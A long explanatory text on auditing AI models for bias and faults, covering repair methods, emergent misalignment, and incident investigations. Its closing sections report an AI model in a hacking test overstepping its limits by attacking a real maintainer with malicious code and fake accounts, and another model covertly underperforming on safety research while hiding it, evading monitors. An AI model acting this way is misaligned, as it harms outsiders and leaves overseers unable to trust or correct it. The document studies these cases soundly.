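The best-known case of a biased target comes from US health care. Hospitals and insurers use commercial algorithms to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex needs. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one of the most widely used. They had the risk scores, medical records and insurance claims of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for its programme if their scores were above the 97th percentile.

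The algorithm did not use race. It took the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs, and predicted how much the patient's care would cost in the following year. The researchers tested whether a given score meant the same thing for both groups:

average of Y for Black patients with score R = average of Y for White patients with score R

This was roughly true when Y was cost. Among patients with scores in the top 5%, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. It was false when Y was health. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, anaemia and kidney failure than White patients with the same score.

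The two results are consistent because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and time off work, as well as doctors' treatment of Black patients and those patients' trust in doctors. An accurate prediction of cost therefore underestimated Black patients' needs. In a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, the Black share of those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

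Even a perfect trace of this algorithm would not have shown the fault on its own, because the fault lay in the developers' choice to predict cost. The trace might have shown that high past spending and a diagnosis of kidney failure raised a patient's score, and both are good reasons to expect high costs. No step in the computation would have looked wrong, and no input would have been a shortcut for predicting cost. An auditor could learn from the documentation that the algorithm predicted cost, but needed health data from outside the model to find out that cost misrepresented need, and for which patients.

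The researchers then trained three new models in the same way, each to predict a different target. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The manufacturer confirmed the original finding on 3.7 million patients. It worked with the researchers to replace cost with an index that combined health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84% without changing the inputs or the training procedure.

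### Hiring decisions and realistic prompts

A language model that reads a résumé usually receives signs of race and gender, such as names and pronouns, so an auditor can change these and compare the decisions. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, did this with real résumés from information technology. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate, in one of four wordings. In bare prompts like those in earlier studies, these instructions kept the racial gap in interview rates under 2 percentage points in all four open models tested.

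The gap grew when they made the prompt more realistic by adding a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, or by telling the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 points. The gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points when the prompt described Meta. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Meta's description includes phrases about welcoming people from all backgrounds, but removing them left gaps of similar size.

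The prompt details interacted unpredictably. With Meta's description and a plain yes-or-no answer, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking the models to reason before answering removed the gap, and adding the top-10% rule brought it back. These models are now old, so the figures are only a baseline. But a paired test measures bias under the auditor's prompt, and its result may not hold under the different prompt that a bank or an employer will use.

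The written reasoning gave no sign of the bias. Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no mention of race or gender in the justifications. The researchers also examined the reasoning for 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet, in its reasoning mode, had reversed its decision when the demographic signal changed. None of it acknowledged the signal.

Removing names would not have solved the problem. When the researchers anonymised the résumés and added membership of a college's alumni network, models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown and Emory. A college may also signal prestige or region, so this paired test alone could not establish that race was the reason.

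Editing the models' activations provided better evidence. For each layer, Karvonen and Marks computed concept vectors for race and gender, and moved every activation along each vector to the midpoint between the two groups, such as Black and White:

b = ½ · (r₁·u + r₂·u)

v′ = v − (v·u − b) · u

Here r₁ and r₂ are the groups' average activations, u is the unit vector in the direction between them, v is the original activation and v′ is the edited one. The method also rescales the direction by how much each activation normally varies. In the loan network, the refused applicant's hidden units are (2, 1) in district 1 and (2, 0) in district 0, so the midpoint sets h2 to 0.5. The score becomes 2·2 − 3·0.5 = 2.5, and the applicant gets the loan in both districts. But the same edit gives an applicant with an income of 2 a score of 0.5, which means a refusal in both districts. Without the edit,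 that applicant would have got the loan in district 0, so the edit makes treatment equal partly by refusing someone new.

In the four open models, the edit brought the gaps below 2.5 points in every setting and typically below 1. Average acceptance rates in settings without bias changed by at most 1.8 points. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The researchers had found the directions using separate artificial examples that signalled race explicitly or through names, yet the edit also reduced the gap between colleges. This is good evidence that the models were inferring race from the college, although it still took a paired test to discover the gap.

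### Biases that nobody listed in advance

Karvonen and Marks chose to test for race and gender bias. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the choice of attributes in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. A language model reads 30 sample applications and proposes attributes that might affect a decision. Other models write two versions of each application, one with the attribute and one without, and the target model judges both. If the attribute makes no difference, about as many decisions should change in one direction as in the other. The procedure reports an attribute only if the imbalance is statistically significant after correction for the number of attributes tested, and if the target model cites the attribute as a reason in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

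They tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. Most showed unspoken effects of gender and of race or ethnicity, usually between 2 and 6 percentage points, in favour of women and minorities. On the résumés that Karvonen and Marks had used, the effects were 3 to 5 points. They also found effects that a standard audit of protected attributes would miss. Three models approved more loans for applicants who seemed proficient in English, and two preferred a formal tone. One preferred job candidates who spoke Spanish, although the job did not require it.

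Claude Sonnet 4 approved one loan application and rejected another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. In its reasoning for the rejection, the debt-to-income ratio was an insurmountable problem, while in its reasoning for the approval, the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Either explanation would have seemed plausible to someone who read it alone.

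To check the procedure, the researchers instructed a model to apply secret biases, and the search found 85% of them. But the search can find only attributes that another model proposes. A rewritten application may also differ in more than the intended attribute. The researchers discarded 42% of the proposed attributes for this reason, but some flawed pairs may have remained. Their test for unspoken bias also cannot recognise when a model cites a proxy, so it would count a refusal that mentions the applicant's district as not mentioning ethnicity.

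### Race in clinical language models

Tools that examine a model's internals might reveal associations that nobody thought to test. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, looked for racial associations in two small Google models, Gemma-2 2B and 9B. They ran hospital discharge summaries through the models and sparse autoencoders, then trained a probe to predict from the autoencoder features whether a patient was Black or White. Only 4.3% of the notes stated the patient's race. In both models, the most predictive feature was active on "Black" and "African American", but also on mentions of cocaine use, incarceration and gunshot wounds.

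They then increased this feature's activation while the model judged whether a patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Doing the same with a feature for White patients changed the share by −1 and 9 points. The prompt required the models to state the patient's race first, and they usually gave it as Black when the Black feature was increased, but none of the reasoning that followed mentioned race.

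This experiment shows that the feature affects the output and that the written reasoning omitted its influence. It is a poor measure of how the models treat real Black patients, because the feature also responds to violence and arrest, and increasing it may have added those ideas directly. Ahsan and Wallace ran a more realistic paired test on patient notes. When they changed only the stated race, the models' preference for "yes" over "no" shifted significantly in all five combinations of task and model. The direction varied, and on one task the smaller model was more inclined to give pain medication to Black patients.

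Removing the feature reduced bias in a simple task. When asked to invent a patient with cocaine addiction, the smaller model described a Black patient 88% of the time. An instruction to avoid stereotypes lowered this to 64%, and removing the feature lowered it to 46%. But on the realistic tasks, removing seven to nine race-related features had no effect in three of the five cases and only a small effect in the other two. An instruction to make no assumptions based on race reduced the bias in four of the five cases, though it overcorrected on cocaine abuse.

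In the hiring study, by contrast, instructions failed and internal edits worked. This may be because the researchers made different kinds of edits. Karvonen and Marks shifted activations along a direction in every layer, while Ahsan and Wallace removed a few features in one layer (extending this to five layers did not help). But removing features had worked for Samuel Marks and colleagues on a gender shortcut in an occupation classifier. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in realistic clinical tasks, race is spread out and entangled with medical concepts. If so, an auditor would face the proxy problem inside the model too, and would have to ask whether an active feature for some illness is really information about race.

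Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, found similar entanglement in three other open models. Some of their clinical notes stated a patient's race, and others only hinted at it, for example by mentioning a Spanish interpreter. For Black patients, direct mentions corresponded to internal units associated with words such as "African", and indirect ones to units associated with "Haiti" and "Caribbean". An auditor who looked only for a unit labelled "Black" could miss the indirect cues. Reversing the effect of selected neurons changed some biased predictions, but substantial effects remained. In GPT-2, by contrast, most of the gender bias passed through a small share of components. However, Hu and colleagues chose neurons only from the last four layers, so some of the remaining effects may have come from earlier ones.

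### Three planted clinical biases

None of these studies measured whether an auditor who did not know the bias would find it. To test this, Wang and colleagues trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B to answer multiple-choice medical questions with one of three biases: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman, recommending aggressive treatment when the patient is young, or choosing a low dose when the patient is Asian. They trained the models only on the choice of answer, so they had not shaped any reasoning the models wrote when asked.

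The audit covered the 163 models that had learned their bias well enough: 61 for race, 59 for gender and 43 for age. The auditor, an AI agent, knew that the model might be biased but not how. It started with ten of the model's answers, three of them from cases that could trigger the bias, and had 15 turns to ask questions. A judge then scored its description of the bias from 1 to 5.

With questioning alone, the auditor did best on race and worst on age. The researchers measured how often each model's reasoning explicitly used the patient's race, sex or age when it chose the biased answer. The averages were 79% for the race models, 44% for gender and 9% for age. Across models, this rate had a correlation of 0.79 with the success of questioning. Part of the correlation may reflect other differences between the three biases, but explicit reasoning plausibly helps, since an auditor can read a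 bias that the model writes down.

Internal tools did not make up for this silence. Honesty steering, the Jacobian lens and a sparse autoencoder all improved results on race, where questioning already worked best, but honesty steering lowered the average score by 0.21 on age, where the auditor most needed help.

Two audits illustrate the difference. One race model chose the lowest dose for a 35-year-old Asian man and wrote that genetic differences might affect his metabolism. The Jacobian lens listed "Asians" and "ethnicity" alongside "dosage", "minimal" and "smaller". The auditor cited these words and correctly identified underdosing. Its score rose from 3.44 to 4.44. In an age model, steering made the model invent a lithium prescription for a patient taking a different drug. The auditor investigated a supposed link between bipolar disorder and lithium, never tested age, and scored 1.00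 instead of 3.11.

Without internal tools, the auditor used an average of only 3.4 of its 15 turns, so it could have asked more questions. But even 15 questions allow only seven paired cases. A model that just met the researchers' standard for the age bias would choose aggressive treatment for about 60% of young patients and 30% of others. In seven pairs, that is roughly four young patients and two others, a difference that chance could easily produce. Reliable paired tests need hundreds of cases, which are easy to run automatically but were not available to this auditor.

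### Matching the method to the bias

| Method | Bias in the route | Bias in the outcomes | Bias in the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution and flip points | Shows use of an input, but not which group it stands for | No | No |
| Paired tests | Show the effect of an attribute the auditor can vary | Only the part that this attribute causes | No |
| Written reasoning | Only if the model mentions the attribute | No | No |
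| Features, lenses and probes | Suggest associations, which need an intervention to confirm | No | No |
| Comparing decisions or error rates by group | No | Yes, with data on group membership | Only if the measure of truth is independent of the target |
| Comparing scores with what the decision is meant to serve | No | Yes, with data on group membership | Yes |

Tracing is therefore most useful for detecting bias in the route. It can show that the district lowered a score, or support the inference that a college affected a hiring decision because the model associated it with race. To detect the other two kinds of bias, an auditor needs the census or health records, which tracing cannot supply. Even for bias in the route, the studies of language models support starting with paired tests whenever the auditor can vary the attribute, and using internal tools when a cue such as a college could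 mean several things.

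## Does locating a fault reveal its source and allow a repair?

In the loan network, the penalty for living in district 1 acts through h2. An auditor can establish this by patching one activation, but the patch does not explain why training produced a unit that penalises the district. Training could have produced the same weights if residents really defaulted more often, if the bank recorded late payments as defaults only in that district, or if a few bad loans dominated a small sample.

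The right repair depends on which history is true. If the records are wrong, switching off h2 removes the penalty from this network, but the next network the bank trains on the same records will probably learn it again. An auditor can locate a fault with the model alone but usually also needs the training data to find its source. The researchers who audited Claude Opus 4.6 could search its data for badly translated examples because they already knew what to look for.

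### Tracing an output to training examples

Training-data attribution scores each training example by how much it contributed to an output. The most direct method is to leave out one example, retrain the model and compare the outputs, but this takes a whole training run for every example. An influence function estimates the result without retraining. It answers a narrower question: how would the output change if training had given this example slightly more weight? Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted it to deep learning in 2017. The formula is

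influence of example z on output f(x) = −∇f(x)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) and ∇f(x) are the gradients of the example's loss and the model's output with respect to the model's weights. H, the Hessian, describes how the average training loss curves around the final weights. The example pulls on the weights, H⁻¹ converts that pull into the shift in weights that would remain once training settled, and ∇f(x) converts the shift into a change in output. Removing one of n examples changes the output by roughly −1/n times its influence.

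Suppose a bank estimates the default rate in district 1 from ten past loans, four of which defaulted. The estimate is 0.4, and each default has an influence of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Removing one default should therefore lower the estimate by about 0.6/10 = 0.06, to 0.34. Recalculating from the other nine loans gives 3/9, or about 0.33, so the approximation is close. But if all four defaults were recording errors, adding up their influences gives an estimate of 0.16 without them, while recalculating from the other six loans gives 0. The approximation is therefore less reliable when an auditor suspects a whole batch of records is faulty.

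The formula is subject to further errors in deep networks. It assumes that training reached the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss, but engineers often stop training earlier, and the loss has many low points, so a retrained network may end up in a different one. Juhan Bae and colleagues found in 2022 that influence functions often match the results of retraining poorly and correspond better to a small adjustment of the existing network. Influence functions may therefore be a poor guide to whether a fault would have arisen without a particular training example.

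The calculation also takes a lot of computation. H has a row and a column for every weight, so for a model with 8 billion weights it would have 64 quintillion entries. Researchers replace it with a simpler approximation, and they often score only a preselected part of the training data because every example needs its own gradient. The auditor still has to choose which output to explain. In the X-ray study by Adebayo and colleagues, that meant picking a tagged image first.

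### Broad misbehaviour after narrow training

Researchers sometimes know which data caused a fault but not why it had that effect. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, and the model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the mechanism by using sparse autoencoders to compare a model's activations before and after such training. They found several "misaligned persona" features, of which a "toxic persona" feature controlled the misbehaviour most strongly and could be used to predict whether a model would show it. They also found that fine-tuning on a few hundred benign examples restored good behaviour. That repair works on the whole model and does not require locating the features.

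If narrow training amplifies features that already exist, those features must come from earlier training. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tried to find out where. They fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and made comparison models with good advice in the same fields. The harmful advice led to misaligned answers to 17–35% of open-ended questions, and the good advice to under 0.5%. For each autoencoder feature they then calculated

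shift = average activation in the misaligned model − average activation in the comparison model

The researchers picked about 30 features per model from those with the largest shifts, choosing ones whose descriptions suggested things like jailbreaks, manipulation or sarcasm. When they strengthened these features one at a time in the comparison models, about a fifth caused misalignment. One feature in Gemma 3 27B raised the misalignment rate to 62%, well above the rate the harmful training had produced. Randomly chosen features with large shifts almost never caused misalignment, which is good evidence that the selected ones matter. However, the size of a feature's shift did not predict how well steering would work. Suppressing some of the features that strongly induced misbehaviour did not remove it from the misaligned models.

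To look for a source, Vetter and colleagues ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated the harmful features. The top documents often featured villains, domination and harmful agency. Fine-tuning models on these human-written documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning them on question-and-answer pairs that a language model had generated from the same content did. A document can therefore strongly activate a feature without reliably producing the behaviour, and the format or machine-written style of the training text also seems to matter.

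The experiment does not show whether such stories helped form the features. Fine-tuning a finished model on some documents differs from training a new one on billions. The developers have also not disclosed the models' original training data, so the million documents were only a substitute.

### Removing artefacts from image classifiers

Repair is easier to study in image classifiers, where people can often see the feature that misled the model. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) extended spectral relevance analysis, which groups similar heatmaps, to the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They ranked classes by how clearly their heatmaps separated into groups, then inspected the groups by hand. They found a watermark in the class "garbage truck" and mannequin heads in "stole" (a kind of shawl). A high rank was a good indicator of an artefact, but a low-ranked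 class could still contain one.

They tried two repairs. The first adds the artefact to images from every class and continues training, so that the artefact no longer predicts any one class. The second leaves the weights unchanged and inserts a projection step, similar to the edit that Karvonen and Marks used against bias in hiring.

The projection moves every activation along the artefact's concept vector to the average position of images without the artefact. Every image's activation then contains the same amount of the artefact, as far as the vector represents it.

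The retraining method worked well on some artefacts and hardly at all on others. When the researchers put a jigsaw pattern on every test image, an ordinary fine-tuned classifier's accuracy collapsed, while the repaired classifier reached about 50% accuracy. The repair made almost no difference for the garbage truck watermark.

A repair made with the projection method can look better than it is. In a collection of skin photographs, colourful plasters appeared only next to harmless moles, so a classifier could learn to treat a plaster as a sign that a lesion was benign. When the researchers added the plaster vector to the activations of one layer, the average probability of the correct diagnosis fell from 0.97 to 0.30. Projection brought it back to 0.96, but this recovery was nearly guaranteed because projection removed the vector they had just added. Heatmaps showed that the vector at this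 layer partly represented the moles. At a later layer, it matched the plasters much more closely.

A classifier trained on photographs of faces had learned to associate shirt collars with men. Projection reduced the influence of collars in photographs of men, but not reliably in photographs of women, where the shortcut would cause errors. The researchers had computed the collar vector from male faces only, because few women in the data wore collars. The vector also seemed to include other features, such as visible ears, and overall accuracy fell after projection.

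### Switching off irrelevant features

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, tackled a case in which the training data could not distinguish the shortcut from the right reason. Their classifier had to tell professors from nurses by reading short biographies, but every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse a woman. It used activations from Pythia-70M, a very small language model. Their repair, SHIFT (sparse human-interpretable feature trimming), works as follows:

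1. Sparse autoencoders rewrite the model's activations as features.
2. Software estimates how much the classifier's output would change if each feature were 0, using gradients to avoid a separate run for every feature.
3. A person examines the features with the largest effects and decides which are irrelevant to the job.
4. Software sets those features to 0. The researchers can then retrain the final classifier on what is left, still using the biased data.

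The tests used biographies of men and women in both professions. The gender column gives the share of outputs that matched the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. The last column gives the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of gender and profession, such as male nurses.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
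| After SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The repaired classifier was almost as good as one trained on balanced data, even though nobody had supplied examples of male nurses or female professors. This is some of the best evidence that a trace can guide a repair. It also helped that gender is easy for a person to recognise and clearly irrelevant to the task. The same may not be true of race in the clinical tasks that Ahsan and Wallace studied.

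The repair also depends on what the autoencoder captures. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated the experiment with autoencoders specialised for the subject, which captured information that the general ones had left in their reconstruction errors. Worst-group accuracy after SHIFT, without retraining, rose from 76.0% with the general autoencoders to 88.5% with the specialised ones. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reports a faster way to select the features, which leaves fewer to inspect and achieves accuracy similar to SHIFT's.

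### Repairs with very little data

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, April 2026) compared five repairs under conditions closer to those in medicine, where data is often scarce. The study used nine versions of five image collections. In eight of the nine versions, the classifier had only 800 training images, and each minority group (images in which the shortcut points to the wrong answer) had eight. The table averages the results over all nine versions.

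| Repair | What it does | Average over groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| Deep feature reweighting | Retrains the last layer on groups of equal size | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | Gives more weight to groups with high losses | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| P-ClArC | Projects out the shortcut's concept vector, as Anders and colleagues did | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| RR-ClArC | Retrains with a penalty for sensitivity to that vector | 78.9% | 60.5% |
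| Counterfactual knowledge distillation | Adds altered images to the training data | 84.1% | 63.4% |

Counterfactual knowledge distillation had the best group average on six of the nine versions. It alters images until the classifier changes its decision, and a teacher then checks whether the correct answer has also changed. If it has not, the altered image probably exposes a shortcut and is added to the training data with its original label. The most successful repair corrected an imbalance in the data instead of editing the part of the network where the shortcut acted.

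Two details of the study favour counterfactual knowledge distillation. The teacher was a model trained on balanced data, which may be more reliable or consistent than a human expert. Deep feature reweighting normally retrains on separate data, but Delzer and Bender reused the original training images to keep the comparison equal. Bender had also led the development of counterfactual knowledge distillation.

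The other four repairs need labels showing which images contain the shortcut. The results above assume correct labels, which auditors rarely have. Spectral relevance analysis gave the researchers nearly perfect labels when the shortcut was as simple as background brightness, but no usable labels when it was a person's gender. In one set of tissue images, the method's clustering picked out a black bar on a few pictures and missed the colour difference the researchers were looking for. With labels from this method, RR-ClArC left a classifier of ovarian follicles less accurate (68.8%) than it was without repair (72.5%).

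Choosing the settings was also unreliable, because most versions had only two validation images per minority group. For P-ClArC, the best layer differed even between two versions of the same collection with the same shortcut. Counterfactual knowledge distillation did not need shortcut labels, but it failed to improve one of the tissue classifiers. The researchers could not determine why.

### The best layer to edit

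One might expect a trace to remove the need to search for the right layer. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts known to GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. They located each fact by causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They added random noise to the subject of a prompt, such as "The Space Needle", so that the model lost the answer, and then restored the original activations in a few neighbouring layers:

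tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noisy) / (p_original − p_noisy)

Each p is the probability of the correct answer. An effect of 1 means restoring those layers fully recovered the fact. The researchers then used an editing method called ROME to change one layer's weights so that the model would give a specified false answer. They measured the increase in that answer's probability as a fraction of the largest possible increase.

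The tracing effect was almost useless for predicting how well an edit worked. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%. At layer 6, ROME's default, edits were slightly less successful for facts with stronger tracing effects there (a correlation of −0.13). Hase and colleagues also tried erasing or strengthening the original fact, along with other editing methods, but the tracing effect never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation. Results were similar for a second model and a second set of facts. Both models are old, and the experiments covered only simple factual statements.

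A likely reason is that all the layers of a transformer add to the same running vector, so an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. The researchers write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". They still consider causal tracing informative about where a model carries a fact, which is a separate question from where best to change it.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, asked whether a successful edit confirms that the right location was found. Earlier researchers had used probes to find 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads that seemed to represent truthfulness, and adding a concept vector to those heads made the model's answers more truthful. The same kind of edit at random heads usually did little, which seemed to confirm the location. But when Wang and Veitch used training to find the best possible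 edit for each set of heads, random heads often worked just as well as the selected ones. Both worked nearly as well as fine-tuning all the model's attention layers. Of 24 single heads chosen at random, five were also about as effective, and none of the five had scored highly on the probe.

The loan network shows that an edit can correct a decision even when it is made in the wrong place. Raising the weight on h1 from 2 to 3.5 gives the refused applicant a score of 3.5·2 − 3·1 = 4, the same as they would have scored in district 0. But h1 does not depend on the district. An applicant with an income of 2 and a debt of 1 would now score 3.5 in district 0 and −2.5 in district 1, so the 6-point penalty remains. Patching h1 with its value from the other district would have avoided the mistake, because h1 is the same in both districts and the score would not have changed. An optimised edit, by contrast,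 can insert values that the model would never produce itself.

An edit in the right place can also fail because it is too small. For the applicant with an income of 2 in district 1, h2 is 2 and the score is −4. Subtracting 1 from h2, which was the right correction for the applicant with an income of 3, raises the score only to −1, and the bank still refuses the loan. An auditor might wrongly conclude that the penalty acts somewhere else. In a larger model, an edit may fail for other reasons, such as a concept vector that mixes several concepts or a second route to the same output.

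An auditor who wants to use an edit as evidence for a trace should therefore compare it with equally well-optimised edits elsewhere in the model, and test it on cases that weren't used to choose it. A bank that only wants to remove the penalty can accept an edit anywhere in the model, as long as changing any applicant's district no longer affects their score and the network still predicts repayment well.

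## Incident investigations, outside access and legal duties to explain

Unlike researchers who plant a fault in a model, people investigating a real incident don't know in advance what they should find. They still have to state publicly what went wrong and how sure they are. Two investigations published in autumn 2026 had to do this, one after a hacking test reached real people and the other after a model did poor work on safety research.

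### A hacking test that reached real people

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well models could break into a simulated network. Its staff had enabled internet access and disabled the developers' safeguards against hacking. AISI ran the challenge 122 times across several models and found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in 10 of the runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project, then used fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

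The test instructions were part of the cause. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), some of them mistakenly prohibited the intended route to the solution. Mythos 5 tried permitted methods first, and when those failed, it looked for another way in. The mistake explains why it searched elsewhere, but not why it attacked a stranger.

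During the run, Mythos 5 referred to its targets as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that in August the institute's researchers were not yet sure "when the agent understood it was taking real world action". The remedy depends on the answer, because a model that mistook a developer for a fictional character might only need clearer information, while one that would have attacked anyway needs different training.

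Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, addressed the question for AISI by replaying the run. A long task produces more text than a model can take in at once, so the software has the model summarise its progress and continue from the summary. The team took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code and used it as follows:

1. They replaced words such as "persona" and "sim" with neutral ones.
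2. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test and that the internet was live.
3. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns while a simulator invented the results of its actions, so that nothing reached the internet.
4. Separately, they asked the model direct questions, such as whether an attack would harm a real person.

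After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But its actions did not change, and even with all 16 additions it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the team also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

The result is hard to explain as an honest mistake, because the added information was enough to correct the model's answers. An auditor who had only asked Mythos 5 about the situation would also have wrongly expected it to stop. Five other models showed the same mismatch, though for three of them it nearly disappeared when the question was simply whether the maintainer was real.

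All 25 runs started from one transcript, so they amount to a single case. To see how general the behaviour was, the team built 100 other simulated hacking challenges and ran eight models on them. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The other six models did so in 8% or fewer.

### Reasons that all pointed one way

When the team asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave reasons that did not support its answer. The most common reason, at 90%, was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Many human developers use such assistants, so the file is not evidence that the maintainer was simulated. Another reason, at 34%, was that the exercise had to be solvable, which assumes that attacking the maintainer was the intended solution.

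Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid reason, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If these were careless mistakes, some would probably have supported the opposite conclusion. Less capable Anthropic models gave fewer invalid reasons, so lack of ability is unlikely to explain them either. In the runs with all 16 additions, the team also asked after every turn whether the maintainer was simulated. The longer Mythos 5 had been working, the more often it said yes, although the evidence did not support this. The attack may therefore have led to the belief at least as much as the belief led to the attack.

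The team concludes that Mythos 5 likely engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning that it reached its conclusion partly because that conclusion would let the task continue. They acknowledge that the written reasoning and the answers are difficult to verify because both come from the model under investigation. The mismatch between the model's answers and its actions is stronger evidence because it does not depend on the model being sincere.

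Anthropic investigated the same run. Its *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. The company also replayed the most serious of these runs, and Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports the results. The table shows them alongside AISI's.

| Where the replay started | Edit | Replays by | Attack began or continued |
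|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | None | Anthropic | 83% |
| Early in the run | The model's own reasoning notes that real people might be harmed | Anthropic | 13% |
| Middle or late in the attack | None | Anthropic | 98% |
| Middle or late in the attack | The transcript shows that the developers are real | Anthropic | 95% |
| Just before submitting the code | 16 pieces of information | AISI | 100% |
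| Just before submitting the code | The same, plus "DO NOT ATTACK" | AISI | 12% |

The drop from 83% to 13% shows that thinking about harm early enough would usually have prevented the attack. It is weaker evidence about why the attack happened, because Anthropic's researchers wrote a thought that the model had not produced. AISI supplied facts and left the model to draw the conclusion. The model could do so when asked, but did not act on it. Timing also mattered. AISI's replays started after the attack had begun, and those without an explicit prohibition resemble Anthropic's later replays. Anthropic suggests that a kind of "momentum" builds up.

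Newer Claude models attacked much less in both sets of experiments. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed, while AISI cannot rule out that the models recognised a test. In AISI's 100 challenges, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in its reasoning in only 2% of runs, and later Claude models did so far more often. More replays of the same kind will not settle why the newer models attacked less if the models recognise those replays as tests too. Subtracting a test-awareness vector from the activations, as Lindsey's team did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, might help, but it requires white-box access.

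The false belief also affects monitoring. In a similar incident at Anthropic, the company's monitor would probably have missed the misconduct because the model's reasoning presented its actions as justified. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as evidence of a fault even when the model writes that its surroundings are simulated. They suspect that training favoured models that reason their way to whatever conclusion lets them finish a task, but they call their evidence relatively indirect because they had no detailed information about the training.

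### Worse work on safety research

OpenAI's staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles during some safety research. To measure the problem, OpenAI compared Astra's performance on matched coding tasks (*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, November 2026). Astra completed about 16% of the graded items when the task was framed as capabilities research and about 10% when it was framed as safety research, and it did not disclose that it was doing worse work.

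GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model, showed essentially no gap. If the safety versions were simply harder, Sol should have done worse on them too. The two comparisons together are good evidence that Astra responded to the framing.

OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. Astra left most items unfinished under either framing, so a monitor that reads one transcript at a time sees a failure that looks ordinary. The gap shows up only across many tasks. Suppose an auditor grades 250 independent items under each framing:

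standard error of the gap = √(0.10 × 0.90 / 250 + 0.16 × 0.84 / 250) ≈ 0.03

A gap of 6 points is then only about two standard errors, barely enough to rule out chance. Broader tests did not reveal the problem either. In September, OpenAI had reported in its Astra system card that the model was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall.

The drop was associated with Astra's ethical doubts. Many of the tasks involved work such as teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI says that openly refusing many of them would arguably have been right. The doubts may have reduced Astra's effort, or some other feature of these tasks may have caused both the doubts and the drop. OpenAI also found that the gap grew during reinforcement learning, but it did not find the exact cause.

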